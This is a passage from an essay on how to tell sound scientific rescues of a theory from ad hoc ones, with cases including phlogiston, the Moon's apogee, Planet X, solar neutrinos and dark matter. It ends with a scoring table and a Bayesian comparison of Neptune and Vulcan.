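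Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated Kirwan's book into French, and it appeared in Paris in 1788 with long rebuttals by her husband and his colleagues. Guyton observed that the whole argument depended on sulphur, phosphorus and metals containing inflammable air, which Kirwan had inferred by analogy but not shown by experiment. Kirwan let the 1789 English edition include the French rebuttals along with his answers.

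Richard Kirwan conceded in 1791, in letters to Claude-Louis Berthollet and Lorenz Crell. "At last I lay down my arms," he wrote, "and abandon phlogiston." He could not produce a clear experiment in which pure air and inflammable air formed fixed air, so he could not show that metals contained inflammable air. No such experiment was possible, because fixed air contains carbon and the other two gases do not.

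### Priestley does not

Priestley at first adopted Cavendish's view of water but later changed it. From 1788 he held that dephlogisticated air consisted of water and a "principle of acidity", which nobody could isolate. When he exploded this air with inflammable air, he usually found some nitrous acid, which he took to be phlogiston combined with the principle of acidity. He believed the water had been in the gases before the explosion.

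Cavendish had already tested the obvious alternative, that the acid came from traces of nitrogen. When the dephlogisticated air was very pure, adding a little nitrogen made the product more acidic, and an excess of inflammable air prevented the acid from forming. Priestley instead supposed that his gases were extremely pure. When critics pointed out that fixed air also appeared, he said that it too came from phlogiston and the acid principle. If only water appeared, he said, the acid might have escaped because it was so volatile. By the end he had retreated to a position that almost any result would have fit.

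By about 1790 a chemist who wanted to keep phlogiston had a choice of theories that disagreed about the commonest gases.

| Chemist | Inflammable air | Dephlogisticated air | Why a calx weighs more than its metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavendish, 1784 | Water and phlogiston | Water lacking phlogiston | It contains water |
| Scheele, 1785 | Phlogiston and a "saline principle" | Saline principle, a little phlogiston and water | Not worked out for metals; burnt phosphorus gains water |
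| Kirwan, 1787 | Phlogiston itself | A distinct gas | It usually contains fixed air |
| Gren, 1788 | A product containing phlogiston | Not a component of any calx | It has lost a substance with negative weight |
| Priestley, 1788–91 | Water and phlogiston | Water and the principle of acidity | Water in one paper, fixed air in another |
| Lavoisier, 1789 | Hydrogen and heat | Oxygen and heat | It contains oxygen |

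Most of these rescues failed for unrelated reasons. Levity conflicted with physics from the start, Kirwan could not produce the fixed air, and Scheele's lost heat turned out to be water. But no experiment on calces or water refuted Cavendish's theory, and its weakness appeared only when he extended it to acids.

The rescues also conflicted with each other. Cavendish's account of water and Kirwan's account of calces disagree about what inflammable air is, and the two men argued about it in print. Lavoisier emphasised such disagreements and called phlogiston a Proteus that changed its form as needed. Chang replies that Christians need not give up Christianity just because its sects disagree. That is a fair defence of any one chemist, but a chemist choosing a theory in 1790 could also see that leading supporters of phlogiston had rejected each other's versions, often with good experiments.

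### What Lavoisier could not explain

Lavoisier's system had its own weightless substance, caloric, the supposed matter of heat. He held that oxygen gas was oxygen combined with caloric, and that burning released the caloric as the oxygen became fixed in a solid or liquid. Morris, in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory*, argues that caloric was an integral part of the system, and the first chapter of Lavoisier's 1789 textbook is about it.

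Lavoisier's explanation of the heat of combustion had clear counterexamples. Burning charcoal gives off plenty of heat even though its product is a gas and the oxygen never becomes fixed in a solid or liquid. Gunpowder burns without any air, and Berthollet pointed out that its oxygen is already in a solid. Chang notes that Lavoisier dealt with gunpowder only by adding hypotheses that led to no successful new predictions.

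Lavoisier also claimed that all acids contain oxygen, and the name he gave it means "acid-former". The claim worked for the acids of sulphur, phosphorus, carbon and nitrogen, but no one could get oxygen out of muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid). Lavoisier listed an undiscovered "muriatic radical" among his simple substances and trusted that better techniques would eventually separate it from its oxygen. A defender of phlogiston might have made the same kind of argument. By 1789 Berthollet had found that prussic acid almost certainly contains no oxygen, and around 1810 Humphry Davy argued that muriatic acid consists only of hydrogen and chlorine. The SHiPS Resource Center, which provides material for science teachers, notes that people at the time recognised the problems with both his theory of acids and caloric.

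Priestley found another difficulty when he thoroughly dried charcoal and the black scale that forms on hot iron, then heated them together and obtained a large amount of inflammable air. On Lavoisier's theory the scale was iron combined with oxygen, so the charcoal should have taken the oxygen and formed fixed air. Inflammable air was hydrogen, which came from water, and there should have been no water present. Priestley pressed this objection from his exile in America, and the new chemistry had no good answer to it. In 1801 William Cruickshank showed that the gas was a second compound of carbon and oxygen, now called carbon monoxide, which burns like hydrogen but is 14 times as dense. Lavoisier's followers had to give up the idea that carbon forms only one such gas, but they did not have to change their account of how elements combine.

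The claims about acids and caloric were also easier to give up than phlogiston. Berthollet proposed defining acids by how they combine with bases, which changed no measured composition. Caloric was supposed to weigh nothing, so dropping it changed no weights.

### Did chemists give up phlogiston too early?

Chang thinks the usual story is unfair to the losing side. For him, the question is whether phlogiston did worse than Lavoisier's theory, and each theory explained some things that the other did not. Because there is no agreed way to add up these successes and failures, he doubts that anyone can go beyond Cavendish's 1784 verdict that phlogiston did at least as well. He also denies that chemists converted quickly and almost unanimously. He lists 24 who resisted or were undecided, and quotes Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, writing in 1800 that the French system "already totters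 on its base".

The list is less impressive than it looks. Torbern Bergman, Scheele and Pierre-Joseph Macquer had all died before Lavoisier's textbook appeared in 1789, and Chang says that most of the younger dissenters did not want to bring phlogiston back. But he shows that doubts about Lavoisier remained respectable for a long time. Some chemists used oxygen to explain weight and kept phlogiston to explain what we now call energy, which was reasonable when the alternative was caloric.

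Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry*, defend the move away from phlogiston as a response to evidence. They argue that two experiments of the period, which chemists on both sides treated as turning points, were crucial in the limited sense that each decided between the testable hypotheses then available. Duhem had argued that physics cannot have crucial experiments because nobody can list every possible alternative, but this more modest claim does not need a complete list.

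Berthollet wrote in May 1785 that he had defended phlogiston as long as Lavoisier could not explain inflammable air and was wrong about nitrous acid. He changed sides once both problems were solved. Until about 1783 a fair judge could have sided with either theory, and Chang is right to object when people write as if Priestley had ignored the obvious in the 1770s. But Cavendish gave his verdict before his own spark experiments of 1785 and before Kirwan failed to produce fixed air.

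Phlogiston had also lost its best evidence by then. Stahl had inferred it because something seemed to pass from charcoal to a calx. Once chemists could collect and weigh oxygen, they found that it passed from the calx to the charcoal, which accounted for the change in weight. Cavendish could still add phlogiston to the explanation, but the experiments on calces no longer gave anyone a reason to.

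In a later book Chang went further, arguing that chemists had killed phlogiston prematurely and that its lost potential is worth recovering. One of his suggestions is to read phlogiston as electrons. An electric current turns water into hydrogen by supplying electrons,

4H₂O + 4e⁻ → 2H₂ + 4OH⁻

which looks like Cavendish's inflammable air, water plus phlogiston, if one treats the hydroxide (OH⁻) as a by-product. But 72 grams of water give 4 grams of hydrogen and 68 of hydroxide, so the "by-product" is 94 per cent of what comes out.

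## What happened when the fault lay elsewhere?

Chemists in 1785 argued about whether phlogiston existed, and astronomers after 1859 argued about whether Vulcan did. In other disputes the error lay in something that neither side had questioned, such as a shortcut in a calculation or an old measurement that everybody used.

### Half the motion of the Moon's apogee

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and the Sun's pull slowly turns it. The orbit's farthest point from the Earth, the apogee, goes once round the Earth in about 8.85 years (Kol 2025, *The simplest complexity*). Newton could account for only half of this motion. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015) notes that he was vague about the gap until the third edition of the *Principia*, in 1726, where he remarked that the apogee moved about twice as fast as he had calculated.

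In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut and Jean le Rond d'Alembert in Paris and Leonhard Euler in Berlin used better mathematics to try again to calculate how fast the Moon's apogee moves. All three also got half the observed rate, or one turn in about 18 years. On 15 November 1747 Clairaut told the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law of gravitation was at fault. He proposed adding a second term that weakened faster with distance, which would matter for the Moon but hardly at all for the planets. *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010) gives this term as 1/r³, but *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke*, by a clergyman who followed the dispute, gives it as a/x⁴.

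Euler agreed that the law was wrong but rejected the new term, because it would be too large at Mercury's distance from the Sun. D'Alembert kept the law, which had explained other irregularities in the Moon's motion, and supposed that the Moon also exerted a magnetic force. The naturalist Buffon objected that anyone could invent a term for each new difficulty. According to IMCCE's *Une brève Histoire de la mécanique céleste* (2022), Buffon's main argument was that a single physical quality must have a single term. This metaphysical argument gave nobody a way to find the error.

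The error was in the approximation. To calculate the Sun's effect on the Moon, one needs to know where the Moon is, which is what one is trying to find. Clairaut got round this by assuming an orbit to start with, an ellipse that turns:

k/r = 1 − e · cos(mv)

Here r is the Moon's distance, v is the angle it has covered, k sets the size of the orbit and e, about 0.055, measures how elongated the orbit is. The number m is slightly less than 1, and the apogee moves forward by (1 − m) × 360° in each revolution. Clairaut found m = 0.995828, which gives 1°30′7″ per revolution. The apogee's observed period of 8.85 years corresponds to about 3°3′ per revolution.

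His solution also contained wobbles that the starting ellipse lacked, all under 1 per cent of the Moon's distance. In 1748 he added them to the starting orbit and repeated the whole long calculation. The wobbles barely changed, but m came out as 0.99164, which gives 3°0′35″.

Euler had thought about these small terms. He wrote that he had been obliged to neglect several of them, and that after investigation he found they would be "far from sufficient" to make up the difference. The modern form of the answer makes his mistake easy to understand. If μ is the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.075, then

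advance per revolution = 360° × (¾μ² + (225/32)μ³ + (4071/128)μ⁴ + …)

The second term is large, even though each new term has an extra factor of about 1/13, because its coefficient is more than nine times the first one's. The first three terms come to 1.51°, 1.06° and 0.36°. Three excellent mathematicians agreed on the wrong answer because they had all stopped at about the same point in the series.

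Murdocke suspected at the time that Clairaut had made a slip, but he could not check because Clairaut kept his calculation secret. So he did his own, using only Newton's propositions, and came within 4 arcseconds of the observed monthly motion. To get this result, he added a second, nearly equal motion for the Earth's small orbit around the centre of gravity it shares with the Moon. This was a mistake, because the two orbits share one long axis, whose motion should be counted only once. Murdocke was right that the law was sound, but because of this mistake his close fit was no evidence for it.

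Clairaut left a sealed account of his new result with the Academy in January 1749, sent another to London so that nobody could claim to have corrected him, and announced the result on 17 May. Euler was so eager to see the method that he got the St Petersburg academy to make the question a prize topic, with himself as a judge. He spent March 1751 checking Clairaut's entry, then wrote to Clairaut that one could only now regard the inverse-square law as "solidly established". The second calculation convinced Euler because it assumed nothing new about nature and had nothing to adjust.

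Euler concluded that if a calculation from Newton's theory disagreed with observation, astronomers should doubt the calculation before the theory. This advice was partly right for Uranus, and Le Verrier began by redoing Bouvard's calculations. It did not help with Mercury, because the calculations were correct.

### Planet X and the mass of Neptune

After Neptune's discovery, small differences remained between the observed and predicted positions of Uranus. In 1915 the American astronomer Percival Lowell used them to predict another planet, which he called Planet X, about 43 AU from the Sun and about seven times as massive as the Earth. Clyde Tombaugh, who later searched for it at Lowell's observatory, told the Academy of Achievement that the differences were so small that it was questionable whether they were real.

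In February 1930 Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of two positions that Lowell had suggested. The Harvard Crimson's *New Planet Ninth of Solar System* reported that the object conformed exactly to Lowell's orbit and compared the discovery with Neptune's. But a random point on the zodiac would fall that close to one of two positions about once in 15 tries, while it would fall within one degree of a single position, as Neptune did when Galle found it, about once in 180. Tombaugh had decided to photograph the whole zodiac, so he would probably have found Pluto wherever it was.

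Lowell had expected a visible disc and a brightness of magnitude 12 or 13, but Pluto, when found, was a point of magnitude 15. Astronomers could still keep the prediction if Pluto was very dark, and in 1931 two of them estimated its mass at about that of the Earth. However, they had worked this out from Pluto's supposed pull on the giant planets, which was the point in dispute. In the same year Ernest W. Brown, an authority on the Moon's motion, correctly argued that no planet beyond Neptune could cause the differences and that Lowell's success was "purely accidental". Peirce had said much the same about Neptune, but he was wrong.

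An independent test came only in 1978, when James Christy discovered Pluto's moon Charon. Its orbit showed that Pluto has about 1/500 of the Earth's mass, about 3,000 times less than Lowell had predicted for his planet. Neptune's moon Triton had provided the same kind of test within months of Neptune's discovery.

Uranus still did not move exactly as predicted, so some astronomers looked for another planet. Harrington (1988), in *The Location of Planet X*, wrote that the planet, "if it exists at all", was most likely in Scorpius. The assumption that needed correcting was the mass of Neptune, which goes into every prediction for Uranus. Astronomers usually state this mass as the number of Neptunes that would equal the Sun. Seidelmann, Duncombe and Klepczynski (1969), in *The Mass of Neptune and the Orbit of Uranus*, obtained 19,349 and cited earlier values of 19,314 from 1898 and 19,094 from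 1910. The highest and lowest of these differ by more than 1 per cent. Measurements from Voyager 2, which passed Neptune in 1989, showed that the mass in use was too high by only 0.5 per cent.

In 1993 Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported that the differences for Uranus disappeared when he used the new mass in the calculations. According to the science writer Ken Croswell, Standish also found that most of the odd observations came from a single telescope, and that two others working in the same period did not show the effect. Croswell adds that Standish found Neptune's own apparent deviations arose because astronomers had not yet watched it complete an orbit. An infrared satellite had also searched 70 per cent of the sky without finding a planet. The New York Times, in a report that the Roanoke Times (1993) reprinted, called Standish's paper an apparent "death blow", but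 Harrington was not deterred.

Anyone judging Planet X in 1988 could have known nearly all of this and had reason for doubt, even without the spacecraft's better value for Neptune's mass. The published values disagreed by more than enough to matter, and the discovery of Pluto had already shown that a planet found near the predicted place might not be the predicted one.

### Where two thirds of the Sun's neutrinos went

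Once Cowan and Reines had detected Pauli's particle, physicists could use it to look inside the Sun, which produces neutrinos in enormous numbers as it turns hydrogen into helium. The American chemist Raymond Davis put 615 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, almost 1.5 km underground, where the rock blocked most other radiation. Now and then a neutrino would change an atom of chlorine in the fluid into radioactive argon:

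neutrino + chlorine-37 → argon-37 + electron

Every month or two Davis flushed out the argon with helium and counted it. The astrophysicist John Bahcall used a model of the Sun's interior to calculate how much he should find. They measured the rate in solar neutrino units, where one unit is one capture a second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. In 1968 Bahcall and his colleagues predicted about 7.5 units, and Davis's first results gave 3 at most. Davis's average over a quarter of a century was 2.56, about a third of the prediction. The tank held roughly 2.2 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37, so that is one new argon atom every two days.

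Davis was claiming to find a couple of dozen atoms in a tank the size of a swimming pool, so it was natural to suspect the experiment. To check for losses, he added a measured amount of ordinary argon in each run and got about 95 per cent of it back. He would have had to lose two atoms out of three to explain the shortfall.

An error in the solar model was a more plausible explanation. Most of the neutrinos Davis could detect came from boron-8, a rare by-product in the Sun's core that forms at a rate roughly proportional to the twentieth power of the temperature there. A core about 5 per cent cooler than the one in Bahcall's model would have removed the anomaly.

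In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that neutrinos change type on their way to the Earth, an explanation that blamed neither man. Physicists already knew of a second type, associated with the muon (a heavy relative of the electron), and later found a third. Davis's chlorine responded only to the electron type. For the types to change, neutrinos had to have mass, and there was no evidence that they did. The differences between the masses and the strength of the mixing were also free parameters. A judge in 1969 could reasonably have thought this the most ad hoc of the three explanations, although it was testable in principle.

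Later experiments ruled out the other two explanations, that Davis had lost atoms and that the solar model was wrong. In 1989 physicists at Kamiokande, a tank of water in a Japanese mine, reported detecting neutrinos from the Sun's direction at about half the predicted rate. They used a completely different method, so lost atoms alone could not explain Davis's low count. In 1993 Bahcall and Hans Bethe compared the results with 1,000 versions of the solar model. None agreed with either experiment, and none gave Davis's result even when adjusted to produce Kamiokande's number of boron neutrinos. A cooler core would reduce boron neutrinos the most, but the two experiments together implied a larger shortfall in the less energetic ones. Astronomers who studied the Sun's vibrations also found that the speed of sound inside it matched Bahcall's model to a fraction of 1 per cent.

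What physicists still lacked was a count of neutrinos of every type. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), two kilometres down in a Canadian nickel mine, used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, whose hydrogen nuclei each contain a proton and a neutron. Two reactions can break such a nucleus apart:

electron neutrino + nucleus → proton + proton + electron

neutrino of any type + nucleus → proton + neutron + neutrino

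In 2001 the SNO team compared its count from the first reaction with a Japanese measurement that was partly sensitive to the other types, and found that the numbers disagreed. In 2002 the team added results from the second reaction and found that about 1.76 million electron neutrinos from boron-8 crossed every square centimetre each second, out of 5.09 million neutrinos of all types. Bahcall's model had predicted a total of 5.05 million. Later in 2002, physicists at KamLAND in Japan found that antineutrinos from nuclear reactors also went missing on the way to their detector, at about the rate that the solar results suggested. Because these antineutrinos did not come from the Sun, the experiment tested the explanation independently.

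Davis and Bahcall had both been right for more than thirty years. The mistake was assuming that an electron neutrino stays one as it travels, which hardly anyone would have thought to check before 1969.

### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

Lahav and Massimi list past and present anomalies in a table with one column for a new entity and one for a new theory. Neptune and the neutrino are in the first column, and general relativity is in the second. Both columns have question marks for the rotation of galaxies.

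The anomaly is older than the debate about it. Reynolds (2018), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, recounts how Fritz Zwicky in 1933 estimated the mass of the Coma cluster of galaxies from how fast its members moved, and got several hundred times the mass he inferred from their light. Better models have since reduced the ratio to about 30. Spiral galaxies showed the same problem. If most of a galaxy's mass M is near its centre, then far from the centre a star at distance r should orbit at a speed of

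v = √(GM/r)

which falls as r grows. Vera Rubin and her colleagues measured 21 spiral galaxies and found no such fall. The speeds stayed level as far out as they could measure.

Most physicists keep the theory of gravity and suppose that each galaxy sits in a large halo of *dark matter*, which gives off no light and would make up about 85 per cent of all matter. In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead, in a theory known as MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics). MOND leaves Newton's law alone where gravity is strong. Below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, gravity weakens more slowly, and far below it the acceleration becomes √(a₀ × Newton's value). Setting this equal to v²/r makes the distance cancel out:

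v⁴ = G · M · a₀

So the speed is the same at every large distance, and it depends only on the visible mass. For a galaxy with 60 billion times the Sun's mass, the formula gives about 176 km a second. Milgrom built the flat curves into MOND, but the rule that mass is proportional to the fourth power of speed is a separate prediction, and astronomers have confirmed it over a wide range of galaxies. The prediction could have failed, as a cruder change to Newton's force shows. Adding a term A/r, which Reynolds discusses, also flattens the curves, but it gives v² = AM, so the speeds rise too quickly with mass.

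Supporters of MOND say that dark matter is the ad hoc hypothesis, since astronomers usually fit a halo to each galaxy with two adjustable numbers, while MOND's constant a₀ is the same for all galaxies. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, grant that MOND predicts the behaviour of galaxies better than the standard model of cosmology does. But they argue that MOND is severely ad hoc on Schindler's account, because it coheres poorly with both accepted theory and known facts, and that dark matter does better. The comparison favours dark matter partly because Schindler's account gives so much weight to background theory, and MOND questions the background theory of gravity.

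The stronger argument for dark matter is that it explains things outside galaxies. The pattern of faint ripples in the radiation left over from the early universe and the way galaxy clusters bend light both fit a universe with about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. MOND alone doesn't explain these, and physicists have ruled out several of the broader theories built on it, though at least one survives. MOND also leaves roughly half of the mass in galaxy clusters unexplained. Some of its supporters proposed that ordinary neutrinos, with a mass of about 2 electronvolts each, make up the difference. In 2025 the KATRIN experiment put the mass below 0.45 electronvolts, so this rescue failed an independent test. A heavier, still undetected kind of neutrino might account for the missing mass, but it would itself be dark matter.

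Dark matter's weak point is that nobody has detected it except through gravity. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, which uses several tonnes of liquid xenon in the same mine where Davis had his tank, published its tightest limit so far in 2025. For a particle about 43 times as heavy as a proton, the cross section for hitting a proton or neutron must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm², thousands of times smaller than the figure that led Bethe and Peierls to despair of detecting the neutrino. As the searches fail, theorists turn to particles that would be harder to find. This is less of a retreat than it looks, because the evidence for dark matter fixes how much of it there is but reveals almost nothing about how it interacts with xenon, whereas observers knew roughly how bright Vulcan should look. A failed search therefore rules out only some candidates, though a detection would settle a great deal.

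In hybrid proposals, dark matter exists and produces MOND-like behaviour inside galaxies. Duerr and Wolf set these aside as combining the worst features of dark matter and MOND, though they allow that one might turn out to be right.

A cleaner test uses pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances. The pull of a star like the Sun drops below a₀ at about 7,000 AU. A pair that size would contain far too little dark matter to notice, so the dark matter theory predicts that the stars should follow Newton's laws, while MOND predicts that they should move about 20 per cent faster. In 2023 the South Korean astronomer Kyu-Hyun Chae reported an excess of about the right size in measurements from the European satellite Gaia. Indranil Banik and colleagues found no excess in data from the same satellite and concluded that MOND was wrong. The two sides disagree mainly about which pairs to include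 and how many of them contain an unseen third star. Gaia's next data release, planned for December 2026, should help astronomers find those stars.

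## Which features told successes from failures at the time?

Nobody yet knows whether dark matter will turn out like Neptune or like Vulcan. Astronomers in 1846 and 1859 were in the same position, and Beyne and Marinoni claim that nobody then could have told the two proposed planets apart. We can test this claim by looking for features that the successful rescues had and the failed ones lacked, using only what people knew when each rescue was proposed.

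### Vulcan was easy to test and the neutrino was not

Popper would have looked first for an independent test, but in the hardest pair of cases, a judge who relied on that alone would have mistaken the failure for the success and vice versa.

Vulcan was easier to test for at first than the neutrino, although only the neutrino turned out to exist. Astronomers could start looking for Vulcan almost at once. PBS describes how Faye's suggestion led them to plan observations for the 1860 eclipse, and others searched old records for overlooked sightings like those found for Uranus. Pauli's neutrino had no comparable test, and in 1934 Bethe and Peierls concluded that there was no practical way of ever observing it.

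Vulcan was easier to test for than the neutrino, but the argument over it lasted longer. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for 49 years, until Perrine's photographs of 1908, whereas Bohr accepted Pauli's side of the argument in 1936, six years after Pauli proposed the neutrino and twenty before anyone detected one. For most of those 49 years, a sighting could have proved that Vulcan existed, but a failed search proved little, because clouds might have hidden the planet or it might have been in front of the Sun. An empty photograph counted for much only once cameras could record every star down to the ninth magnitude. Physicists could check some of the neutrino's consequences, such as the shape of the electron spectrum, without detecting one. So when judging a test, it helps to ask what people will conclude if it fails.

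Scientists do not seem to have used testability to decide which rescues were ad hoc either. Schindler cites the historian Gerald Holton, who found that physicists had no real interest in the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction's further predictions when they judged it. Schindler also follows Leplin in finding no evidence that anyone thought the Neptune hypothesis unsound, even before Galle found the planet.

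### Nine rescues scored on the day

In the table, + means the feature favoured the rescue on the scoring date, − means it counted against the rescue, and 0 means it was mixed or made little difference. A + under "contrary evidence" therefore means there was hardly any, and a + under "rivals" means they were weak. The retreat column uses later events, so nobody could have filled it in on the scoring date.

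| Rescue and scoring date | Independent test | Contrary evidence | Facts explained against free parameters | Support for the assumption given up | Record of the core claim | Rivals | Later retreat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet beyond Uranus, August 1846 | + | + | + | + | + | + | No | Real |
| Planet inside Mercury's orbit, September 1859 | + | − | − | − | + | + | Yes | False |
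| Pauli's particle, October 1931 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − | Partly | Real |
| Pauli's particle in Fermi's theory, late 1934 | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | No | Real |
| Phlogiston with negative weight, 1772 | + | − | − | − | 0 | + | No | False |
| Cavendish's water theory, 1784 | − | + | 0 | + | 0 | − | No | False |
| Planet X, 1915 | + | + | − | + | + | − | Yes | False |
| Neutrinos that change type, 1969 | 0 | + | − | + | 0 | − | No | Real |
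| Dark matter, 2026 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | Partly | Unknown |

**Independent test.** Astronomers already had telescopes that could show any of the three planets. Anyone who doubted in 1772 that phlogiston had negative weight could test the claim by timing a pendulum. Cavendish gets a minus because his theory and Lavoisier's predicted the same gas from heated mercury calx. The upper end of the electron spectrum, which Pauli and Bohr discussed in 1931, tested Bohr's proposal more directly than it tested Pauli's particle. In 1934 physicists could check Fermi's curves but could not detect a neutrino. The 1969 proposal needed detectors that nobody had built. A search for dark matter can confirm that it exists but can hardly rule it out.

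The **contrary evidence** and **support for the assumption given up** columns agree in every row except the last. A rescue denies the assumption it replaces, so evidence for the assumption is usually evidence against the rescue.

- Before the summer of 1846 nobody had searched for a planet beyond Uranus, and the search that James Challis began at Cambridge at the end of July was only weeks old on the scoring date. The belief that nothing was there therefore had almost no support.
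- By 1859 Schwabe and Herrick had watched the Sun for years without seeing a planet cross it. Le Verrier preferred a ring of small bodies for this reason, and the ring would get 0 in both columns.
- In 1931 nobody had looked for Pauli's particle, though he thought somebody should have noticed it. Physicists believed that matter consisted only of protons and electrons, but nitrogen-14 already contradicted that.
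- By 1934 experimenters had discovered the neutron and the positron, and Bethe and Peierls had explained why nobody had seen a neutrino.
- In 1772 Newton's pendulum experiments had long since shown that weight is proportional to mass.
- By 1784 chemists knew that metals absorb something from the air, so Cavendish gave up nothing by admitting it, and no experiment on calces or water contradicted him.
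- In 1915 no search had ruled out a faint planet beyond Neptune.
- In 1969 hardly anyone had asked whether a neutrino keeps its type.
- By 2026 detectors had found no dark matter, which rules out only some candidates. The assumption that all matter shines never had much support. According to Beyne and Marinoni, Kelvin was already writing about "dark bodies" in 1904, and Kapteyn used the term "dark matter" in 1922.

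**Facts explained against free parameters.** Le Verrier had 262 modern positions of Uranus, the old sightings and the errors Airy had found in its predicted distance, against eight or nine adjustable numbers. For Mercury he had one unexplained number and had to choose at least a mass and a distance. Chemists in 1772 also had one fact, the gain in weight, and could give phlogiston as much levity as they needed. Lowell's differences were so small that they might have been errors, and they led him to two possible positions. In 1969 there was one shortfall of solar neutrinos to explain, with two free numbers. Pauli's particle addressed two anomalies in 1931, but its mass, magnetism and penetrating power were all open. By 1934 Fermi's theory accounted for the spectrum and for Sargent's data on lifetimes, with little left to adjust. Cavendish could explain the same weights as Lavoisier if phlogiston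 weighed next to nothing. Dark matter gets a + because the same amount of it explains both the ripples in the early universe's radiation and the way clusters bend light. The score would be lower for galaxies alone, where Duerr and Wolf describe a pattern called Renzo's rule. Every bump in a galaxy's light has a matching bump in its rotation speeds, which is surprising if unseen matter controls the rotation.

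**Record of the core claim.** Newton's law had the best record of any theory in science. Smith reports that by the end of the nineteenth century it gave the planets' positions to within 2 or 3 arcseconds, about a hundred times better than Kepler's rules. He adds that the calculated positions hardly ever all agreed with observation, so an unexplained discrepancy was normal and did not suggest that the law was failing. Energy conservation also had a strong record, including experiments on single collisions. The theory of gravity that dark matter rescues has a strong record too, though less so where gravity is very weak. Phlogiston explained a great deal but predicted no quantities. Bahcall's model of the Sun was new in 1969, so it had little record.

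The strength of rival explanations varied from case to case. Bessel had tried to modify gravity for Uranus and given up. For Mercury, Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Everyone Went on a Wild Goose Chase* mentions the suggestion that Venus was heavier than thought, which the Glasgow Philosophical Society considered highly unlikely for other reasons. In 1859 nobody had a modified law of gravity that explained Mercury's motion. In 1772 Lavoisier had not yet shown that metals absorb air, but by 1784 he was a serious rival to Cavendish. Bohr's proposal was respectable in 1931 but in serious trouble after Ellis and Mott's work on the upper limit. Simple error was a strong rival to Planet X, because published values for Neptune's mass still disagreed. A slightly cooler Sun was a strong rival in 1969. Modified gravity does well inside galaxies but badly outside them.

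### What the scores have in common

Contrary evidence is a good warning sign, since the only two rescues with a minus for it, Vulcan and negative weight, both failed. But a plus is not very reassuring, because Cavendish's theory and Planet X each had one and failed.

Comparing facts with free parameters works a little better, because both a plus and a minus are informative. Both rescues with a plus and a known outcome were right, and three of the four with a minus were wrong. The exception is the 1969 neutrino proposal. On its scoring date it looked slightly worse than Planet X did in 1915, and no weighting of the six columns that gives credit for good marks would rank it higher. A judge who accepted the neutrino proposal and rejected Planet X would therefore have been right by luck.

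The other columns do not separate the successes from the failures. Newton's law was the core claim in one success and two failures. Neptune had weak rivals, but so did Vulcan and negative weight. In 1859 nobody had thought of the theory that correctly explains Mercury's orbit, and few chemists had read the correct explanation of the weight of calces. A rescue's rivals may be weak because nobody has worked on them.

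The only full retreats were in failed rescues, those that proposed an unphotographable swarm near Mercury and a very dark Pluto. But Pauli came close to one when he dropped the neutrino's magnetism, so a partial retreat is weak evidence of failure. Later support was a better guide. The neutrino's score rose from one + to five between 1931 and 1934, because Fermi's theory connected it with facts unrelated to the missing energy. The proposed matter near Mercury never gained that kind of support. Scoring a rescue again after a few years may therefore be more useful than scoring it carefully once.

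This goes against Beyne and Marinoni's claim about Le Verrier. When he made his two proposals, in August 1846 and September 1859, they differed in how much people had already searched and in how much the data determined. He pointed out the first difference himself when he objected to a single planet. A fair judge in 1859 could have known that Vulcan was a much weaker proposal than Neptune had been, though not that it was false.

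### Costa's calculation for the two planets

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, puts numbers on this comparison, using a method from Bayesian statistics. For each hypothesis one calculates how probable it makes the observed data, averaged over all the values that its free parameters might have had. The ratio of two such averages is the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying it by the odds one gave the hypotheses beforehand gives the odds afterwards:

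odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

Most of the columns in the table fit into this arrangement. A hypothesis with many free parameters spreads its probability over many possible results, which lowers its average likelihood. Failed searches count as further data, the core claim's record affects the prior odds, and the rival's average likelihood is the other term in the ratio.

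For Uranus, Costa compares an unseen planet with the hypothesis that there is none and that the errors are random. He supposes that each error yᵢ equals A·gᵢ plus noise, where gᵢ is the pattern the planet would produce and A is its unknown strength. If σ is the typical size of the noise and τ the range of strengths one thought plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor for the planet is

B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) · exp( ½ · λ/(1 + λ) · z² )

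Here λ = (τ²/σ²) Σgᵢ², and z² measures how closely the errors follow the pattern. The first factor is the penalty for leaving A free, and the second is the reward for a good fit.

Costa credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with showing that B was enormous for Uranus, but gives no value. A made-up example shows why B would be so large. Suppose ten observations are each 20 arcseconds off in the way the planet would cause, with noise of 5 arcseconds and a plausible range that matches the errors. Then z² and λ are both 160, and B is about 3 × 10³³. The formula leaves out the penalty for the planet's position, distance and orbital shape, which Le Verrier also had to fit. But even if each of four further numbers reduced B by a factor of a hundred, it would still be above 10²⁵.

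Mercury's unexplained shift is 43 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Costa assumes that unseen matter near the Sun could shift the orbit in either direction, typically by about 20 arcseconds, which gives an average probability density at 43 of about 0.002. He then treats the failed searches for that matter as a direct measurement of its effect, with a result of 0 give or take 5, and the density falls to about 10⁻¹⁸. General relativity predicts 43 with nothing to adjust, which gives a density of 0.798, so the Bayes factor favours it over unseen matter by about 6 × 10¹⁷.

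The verdict depends heavily on how much weight the failed searches receive. The other rows below change only that weight and keep Costa's other figures.

| Effect of unseen matter, according to failed searches | Density at 43 arcseconds | Bayes factor for general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| No searches counted | 0.0020 | 400 |
| 0 ± 20 | 0.00028 | 2,900 |
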